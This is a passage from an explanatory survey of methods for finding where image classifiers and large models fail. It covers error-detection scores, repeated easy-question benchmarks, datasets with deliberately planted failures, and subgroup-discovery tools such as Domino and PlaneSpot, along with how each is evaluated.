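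ImageNet-A can have too many failures for comparing search methods, though. When a model misclassifies 98 percent of the images, even a perfect search finds only 1.02 times as many errors as random sampling. A stronger model leaves more room for a search to do well. ViT-22B misclassifies about 1,200 images, so a perfect search could find about six times as many errors as random sampling.

### Catching confident errors

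A system that sends only low-confidence answers to a person misses errors the classifier makes with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, October 2026) presented CANARY, a method for catching these errors without retraining the classifier.

Just before its final layer, a network describes each image by a long list of numbers, its features. ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, uses 768 of them. The confidence score compresses them all into one number, so two images can have the same confidence and very different features. CANARY uses some of what the confidence score loses:

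1. It takes the features of all the training images that the network classified correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes these. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 numbers per image, called the residual. The removed directions mostly separate one class from another, which the confidence score already reflects.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the image's residual to its 100th-nearest neighbor among the training images of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
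3. It converts both the confidence and the distance into values between 0 and 1 by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images.
4. It combines the two values into one score:

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$$

Here $s_m$ is the value for confidence and $s_r$ is the value for the residual, and a lower $S$ means an error is more likely. Shin and Kim chose the weight $w$ using ordinary ImageNet images and got values between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence always counts for more than the residual.

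Suppose a network classifies a dumpster as a garbage truck, with higher confidence than it has for 90 percent of its correct answers. Then $s_m$ is 0.9. If only 1 percent of correctly classified images are as unusual for their class as this one, $s_r$ is 0.01. With $w = 0.8$, the score is about −1.0. An image with a typical residual ($s_r = 0.5$) would score that low only if its $s_m$ were about 0.34. A system that checks the lowest scores first would therefore reach the dumpster much sooner than one that uses confidence alone.

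Shin and Kim tested five networks on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and the 75 versions of ImageNet-C. On their main measure, CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations. The three losses were tiny, and the gains were mostly small. The table gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen error. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Every column except the last shows results for ranking by confidence alone.

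| Network | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A with CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Confidence separates errors from correct answers far less well on ImageNet-A than on the other sets, probably because of how Hendrycks and colleagues chose the images. On ordinary or corrupted photographs, many correct answers are on easy images, where confidence is close to 1. Many errors are near misses, which are easy to detect because the network splits its confidence between the right class and a wrong one. ImageNet-A's filter removed the photographs that were easy for ResNet-50, and also the near misses, where it gave the right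 class more than 15 percent confidence. On the photographs that remain, correct answers tend to have low confidence and errors can have quite high confidence.

Two patterns in the table fit this explanation. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet also contain real pictures unlike ImageNet's usual ones, but confidence identifies errors almost as well on them as on corrupted images, so unfamiliar pictures alone don't explain the drop. The worst result on ImageNet-A is also for ResNet-50, the architecture used to select the photographs. Still, ImageNet-A's photographs may differ in other ways, such as having more cluttered scenes. Ranking errors on an unfiltered sample from the same websites would test the explanation directly.

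Whatever the cause, a confidence-based search looks nearly useless to a researcher who tests it only on ImageNet-A with ResNet-50, but effective to one who uses ImageNet-C. CANARY hardly changes this, and it can't catch an image whose features look entirely typical of the wrong class, a limit that Shin and Kim acknowledge.

### Easy questions that models get wrong some of the time

High accuracy can also hide failures in today's large AI models, which may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that most people find easy, some with pictures and some with only text. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

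The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, these five averaged 86 percent, ranging from about 80 to 92 percent. All five reached 100 percent when one success per family was enough, so they could do every kind of task, but not reliably.

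Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The stricter score is still closer to what matters to a company that uses a model thousands of times a day without checking each answer.

A model that answers 96 to 98 percent of 544 questions correctly on a single try makes only about 11 to 22 errors, roughly as many as a strong classifier makes on MNIST's test set. A researcher who ran each question once would have very few failures to study, and might miss a question that the model gets wrong one time in five. Repeating questions and varying them slightly is a simple way to search for failures, and it needs no new kind of task.

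Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped much less on these questions than on text and symbols, perhaps because it can't recover a detail that a model misread in the picture. Easy questions about pictures are therefore a good place to start looking for failures in current models.

Kelly and colleagues also selected their questions by failure, but with a much looser filter than the one used for ImageNet-A. They tried each original question four times on each of five models and kept it if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong, so a model could still get nearly all of the questions right. The 2 to 4 percent error rate is still probably higher than these models would have on unfiltered easy questions, and models that resemble those five may be at a disadvantage.

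*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about pictures, avoids this problem in principle. The paper argues that researchers should establish what people can see without regard to how models perform. Ambiguous questions were removed, and the answers and the visual evidence for them were checked, but models still showed consistent weaknesses. Questions chosen this way stay in the test whether or not a model answers them correctly, so the error rate describes the whole set of tasks, not just the tasks an earlier model got wrong.

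## Datasets with planted failures for testing the search itself

Researchers usually can't tell what share of a classifier's failures a search has found. Even relabeling every image, as Volkov and colleagues did for ImageNet, only identifies the individual images a classifier gets wrong. It doesn't identify the subgroups the classifier handles badly, meaning sets of images that share a property, such as sevens written with a crossbar. Any dataset has too many possible subgroups to check them all.

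Researchers test the search itself by planting failures. They train a classifier to fail on a chosen subgroup, run the search without the subgroup's labels, and measure recall, which is the share of the planted failures or of the subgroup that the search finds.

### An example with thick-stroked sevens

MNIST's test set has about 1,000 sevens. *Morpho-MNIST* (2018) describes tools that estimate the thickness of a digit's strokes and can roughly double it. A researcher could use them to pick out or create 200 thick-stroked sevens, or 2 percent of a 10,000-image test set. Most thickened digits still look very plausible, according to the paper, and a 7 has no loop for the extra ink to fill.

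Next, the researcher has to make the classifier fail. One way is to relabel some of the thick sevens in the training set as ones, and adjust the number until the classifier misclassifies 80 percent of the thick sevens in the test set. The test labels stay correct. This plants 160 failures, compared with about 20 natural errors, and the classifier is still about 98.2 percent accurate overall.

Suppose a search ranks all 10,000 images without using their labels, and a person checks the top 200. If these include 120 of the 160 planted failures, the recall is 75 percent. A random sample of 200 would contain about three. The researcher can also look at the 40 that the search missed.

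The 160 failures have one cause, so a search that groups similar images will tend to find most of them or hardly any. Because they aren't independent trials, a researcher comparing two searches has to plant failures in many different subgroups, such as slanted fours or small nines, using separately trained classifiers.

Researchers can also plant a failure without wrong labels, by making one kind of image rare in the training set. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) uses a version of MNIST in which the classifier separates digits below five from the rest, and the training set keeps only 5 percent of the eights. This is closer than mislabeling to how some natural failures arise. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2019) reports that ordinary MNIST already contains rare kinds of 4 and 7.

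### Colored MNIST and Waterbirds

Colored MNIST ties a digit's color to its label. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the recipe:

1. Label the digits 0 to 4 as class 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as class 1.
2. Flip the label of each image with a probability of 25 percent.
3. Color class 1 red and class 0 green, but swap the colors on 10 percent of the images in one training set, 20 percent in another, and 90 percent in the test set.

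During training, color predicts the label 80 to 90 percent of the time and the digit's shape only 75 percent of the time, so an ordinary network learns to rely on color. One such network was 87.4 percent accurate on the training images and 17.1 percent accurate on the test images, which implies that it was right on only about 8 percent of the images with swapped colors. A network trained on grey versions of the same images was 73 percent accurate on the test set.

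The paper uses Colored MNIST to compare training methods, which succeed if they bring test accuracy close to 75 percent. To test a search, a researcher would instead count how many of the images with swapped colors it finds. A search has little room to beat random sampling on the original test set, because the ordinary network gets 83 percent of it wrong. A held-out set colored like the training data would work better. The flipped labels also create false failures. If a classifier used color alone, a quarter of its errors would be on images with deliberately wrong labels.

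In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is correlated with the type of bird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds are on water and 95 percent of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, so that it has enough images of the rare combinations.

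A ResNet-50 averaged 97.3 percent accuracy when the four combinations of bird type and background were weighted as in the training set, but it was only 60 percent accurate on the worst combination. Sagawa and colleagues score training methods by this worst-group accuracy. A search for failures succeeds if it returns clusters made up mostly of birds on the "wrong" background.

How badly the classifier fails depends on its training. After one pass through the training images instead of 300, average accuracy was still 93.8 percent, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7 percent. The failures may therefore be much harder to find in one Waterbirds paper than in another, and a reader needs each paper's worst-group accuracy to compare them.

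### SpotCheck and its scoring

A classifier trained on Waterbirds may have weaknesses that nobody planted, so if a search returns a cluster outside the planted subgroups, the researcher can't easily tell whether it is a false alarm. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) removed this doubt with SpotCheck, a program that draws simple images of squares, circles, rectangles and text.

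The classifier decides whether an image contains a square. Each planted subgroup is defined by a combination of features, such as a square together with a large striped circle, and every training image in the subgroup gets the wrong label. Because the program controls all the features, the researchers could confirm that their classifiers were about 99 percent accurate outside the planted subgroups and almost always wrong inside them. They used 100 classifiers, each with one to three planted subgroups.

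To score a search, they compare each cluster $C$ with each planted subgroup $S$:

$$\text{precision}(C, S) = \frac{|C \cap S|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall}(S) = \frac{|(C_1 \cup C_2 \cup \dots) \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Here $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are the clusters whose precision for $S$ is at least 0.8. The search finds $S$ if these clusters together contain at least 80 percent of $S$. The discovery rate is the share of planted subgroups found, and the false discovery rate is the share of clusters that match no planted subgroup.

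Suppose there are 200 thick sevens, and a search returns a cluster of 100 digits, 90 of them thick sevens. The cluster's precision is 90 percent, but its recall is only 45 percent, so the subgroup doesn't count as found, even though a person would probably see the pattern. If a second cluster of 90 digits contains another 80 thick sevens, the two clusters together have a recall of 85 percent, and the subgroup counts as found.

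### How Domino and PlaneSpot work

Subgroup discovery methods look for clusters of similar images that a classifier often gets wrong. They need a classifier and a set of labeled images, but no list of possible subgroups. (Papers also call the subgroups "slices" or "blindspots".)

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method with three steps:

1. **Embed.** CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar numbers.
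2. **Cluster.** A statistical model groups images that have similar content, the same recorded label and the same classifier output.
3. **Describe.** The program averages the numbers for a cluster, subtracts the average for its most common class, and picks the closest match from thousands of phrases.

The clustering step chooses the clusters that maximize

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

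where $S_j$ is a cluster, $z_i$ the list of numbers for image $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's output. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the kind of error and less to the content. In the digit example, a good cluster would contain images with thick strokes, the label 7 and the output 1.

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced along with SpotCheck, uses the classifier's own view of the images:

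1. Take all the images of one class, such as the sevens, and record the features that the classifier computes just before its final layer.
2. Compress the features into two coordinates, so that each image becomes a point on a plane.
3. Add the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a chosen weight, as a third coordinate.
4. Group the points into clusters, using a standard criterion to choose how many.
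5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

A cluster of all 200 thick sevens, 160 of them misread, would score 0.8 × 160 = 128. A cluster of five sevens, all misread, would score only 5, so larger problems rank first.

With either method, a person then looks at the top images in each cluster and tries to work out what they have in common.

### How many planted subgroups the methods find

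Plumb and colleagues ran four methods on SpotCheck and then on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, where they planted failures by mislabeling subgroups such as photographs showing elephants and people together. Two of the methods were Spotlight, which looks for dense regions of images with high error, and Barlow, which builds a decision tree from the features of an adversarially trained network.

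| Method | Subgroups found, SpotCheck (%) | False clusters, SpotCheck (%) | Subgroups found, COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88 | 2 | 48 |
| Spotlight | 79 | 9 | 14 |
| Domino | 64 | 7 | 38 |
| Barlow | 43 | 3 | 9 |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues lowered the thresholds for precision and recall from 0.8 to 0.5. Planting failures was also less reliable with photographs. The network learned all the intended failures in only 65 of 90 attempts, and the researchers excluded the other 25. On both kinds of image, the methods found a smaller share of the planted subgroups when a classifier had more of them. On SpotCheck, they often merged several subgroups into one cluster.

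Even these rates may be optimistic. For SpotCheck, the researchers tuned each method on 20 other classifiers whose planted subgroups they knew, and someone searching for unknown failures can't do that.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 planted subgroups in faces, other photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted failures by making a subgroup rare, linking a label to an unrelated property, or mislabeling more of a subgroup's examples. Domino found 36 percent of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its top phrase named the subgroup correctly in about 35 percent of cases.

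When the planted failure was a misleading link between a label and another property, a much simpler baseline that only sorts images by recorded label and classifier output did better than Domino's clustering. The same baseline would do very well on the thick sevens, since almost every 7 misclassified as a 1 would be a planted failure. A paper that tests a search on one dominant planted failure should therefore include this baseline.

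Later comparisons rank the methods differently. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 public test cases from the work on Domino. Its own method usually came first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and then PlaneSpot, which had been the best method on SpotCheck.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) compares methods on four datasets with known weak subgroups: Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity faces), MetaShift (cats usually indoors and dogs usually outdoors), and MNIST-Sum, in which the classifier adds two digits between 0 and 3. For MNIST-Sum, the researchers colored 90 percent of the pairs of ones red and made pairs of twos rare, so the weak subgroups are uncolored pairs of ones and all pairs of twos.

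The score for each known subgroup was the share of the top ten images in its best-matching cluster that belonged to the subgroup. GEORGE, from *No Subclass Left Behind*, clusters the images in each class by the network's features. HiBug2 checks combinations of named attributes, and K-means is a basic clustering method that doesn't use the classifier's errors.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
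|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| K-means | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE works only on networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then use them to choose a label. The list included the background for Waterbirds and "red" for MNIST-Sum, which gave CB-SLICE an advantage. Its high scores therefore don't show that it would find a failure whose cause is missing from the list, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse when the list is incomplete.

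A score based on ten images can also be misleading. On Waterbirds, about half of the top ten images in Domino's best-matching clusters belonged to the planted subgroup, but only 5 percent of all the images in those clusters did. Precision alone doesn't measure how much of a planted subgroup a search missed. Recall does, but *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that it depends heavily on the rule for matching clusters to subgroups, and that earlier work has mostly reported precision among the top images.

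Other recent work plants a wider range of failures. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces 130 models that each rely on a planted property, covering 18 types of reliance. The paper uses them to test an AI agent that describes in words what a model relies on. In these tests, the agent did better when it reviewed and revised its conclusions.

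### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A cluster is useful only if someone can work out what it shows. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* with 15 computer science students and a network's natural errors on COCO. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, chosen by Domino, by PlaneSpot or at random from the network's errors, and described the kind of image the network seemed to do badly on.

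The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs matching each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the average for that kind of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions (%) |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73 |
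| PlaneSpot | 49 |
| Random errors | 35 |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was clearly larger than chance would explain. Descriptions that fitted more of a cluster's photographs were no more likely to be correct. Of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions.

Search methods favor images that the classifier got wrong, which can make a failure look more widespread than it is. Suppose a classifier reads 90 percent of sevens with a crossbar correctly. A search that returns only the other 10 percent produces a tidy cluster, and a person may conclude that the classifier can't read sevens with crossbars at all. To check, they would need to test the classifier on more sevens with crossbars, including ones the search did not select.

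People also interpreted the same cluster differently. Three students described each cluster, and all three descriptions were equivalent for only 25 percent of the Domino and PlaneSpot clusters. One cluster they agreed on showed broccoli on pizza.

### Do planted failures predict success on natural ones?

Planted failures are probably simpler than most natural ones. A red digit or a pasted background is a single clear property, and a planted failure can affect nearly every image that has it. A natural failure may require a faint stroke, an unusual slant and bad cropping all at once. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether failures planted through wrong labels differ from natural ones.

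A search that misses an obvious planted failure is unlikely to find a subtler natural one, so planted failures are a sensible minimum test. But one bad result isn't enough to reject a method. Spotlight found 79 percent of the planted subgroups on SpotCheck and almost nothing on Waterbirds, so a researcher who had tried only Waterbirds would have dismissed it.

The way researchers plant a failure can also favor certain methods. A network has to learn to distinguish a mislabeled subgroup from other images to be wrong on that subgroup and right elsewhere. Its features then separate the subgroup, which probably helps methods such as PlaneSpot that cluster those features. The features may not separate natural failures in this way. With trained image classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that clustering on the classifier's own features was nearly 15 percentage points less precise than clustering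 on CLIP's. The gap was much smaller when the classifier had learned a misleading correlation.

The evidence on natural failures is limited and mixed. PlaneSpot found more planted subgroups than Domino on COCO, but people wrote more correct descriptions of natural errors there when using Domino's clusters. The planted test did not predict which method would help people more, though the two studies measured different things and the gap in the human study may be partly luck.

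Some searches that find planted failures find natural ones too. On MNIST-Sum, CB-SLICE also found that the classifier tended to misread a 3 on the right as a 2, an error nobody had planted.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, ran both kinds of test with a simplified version of Domino. They first added vertical lines and a hospital tag to chest X-rays, more often when the patient had the disease, and trained a classifier on the resulting images. The simplified Domino separated all four combinations of the two marks with only mild mixing.

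They then applied it to a classifier that detects enlarged hearts in unaltered X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 92 percent across the 15 clusters, compared with 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded details such as age, sex and type of view. The range across clusters is wider in part because the method groups images partly by the classifier's output. The worst cluster consisted almost entirely of X-rays that the classifier had called diseased, so it was bound to contain many of the false alarms.

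Many X-rays in the second-worst cluster showed pacemakers, which suggested that the classifier was relying on them. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to do better on that cluster, and its balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so the gain could be due to chance. Other clusters remained unexplained. Two had similar recorded details but differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy, and a specialist would have to examine the X-rays to look for a cause.
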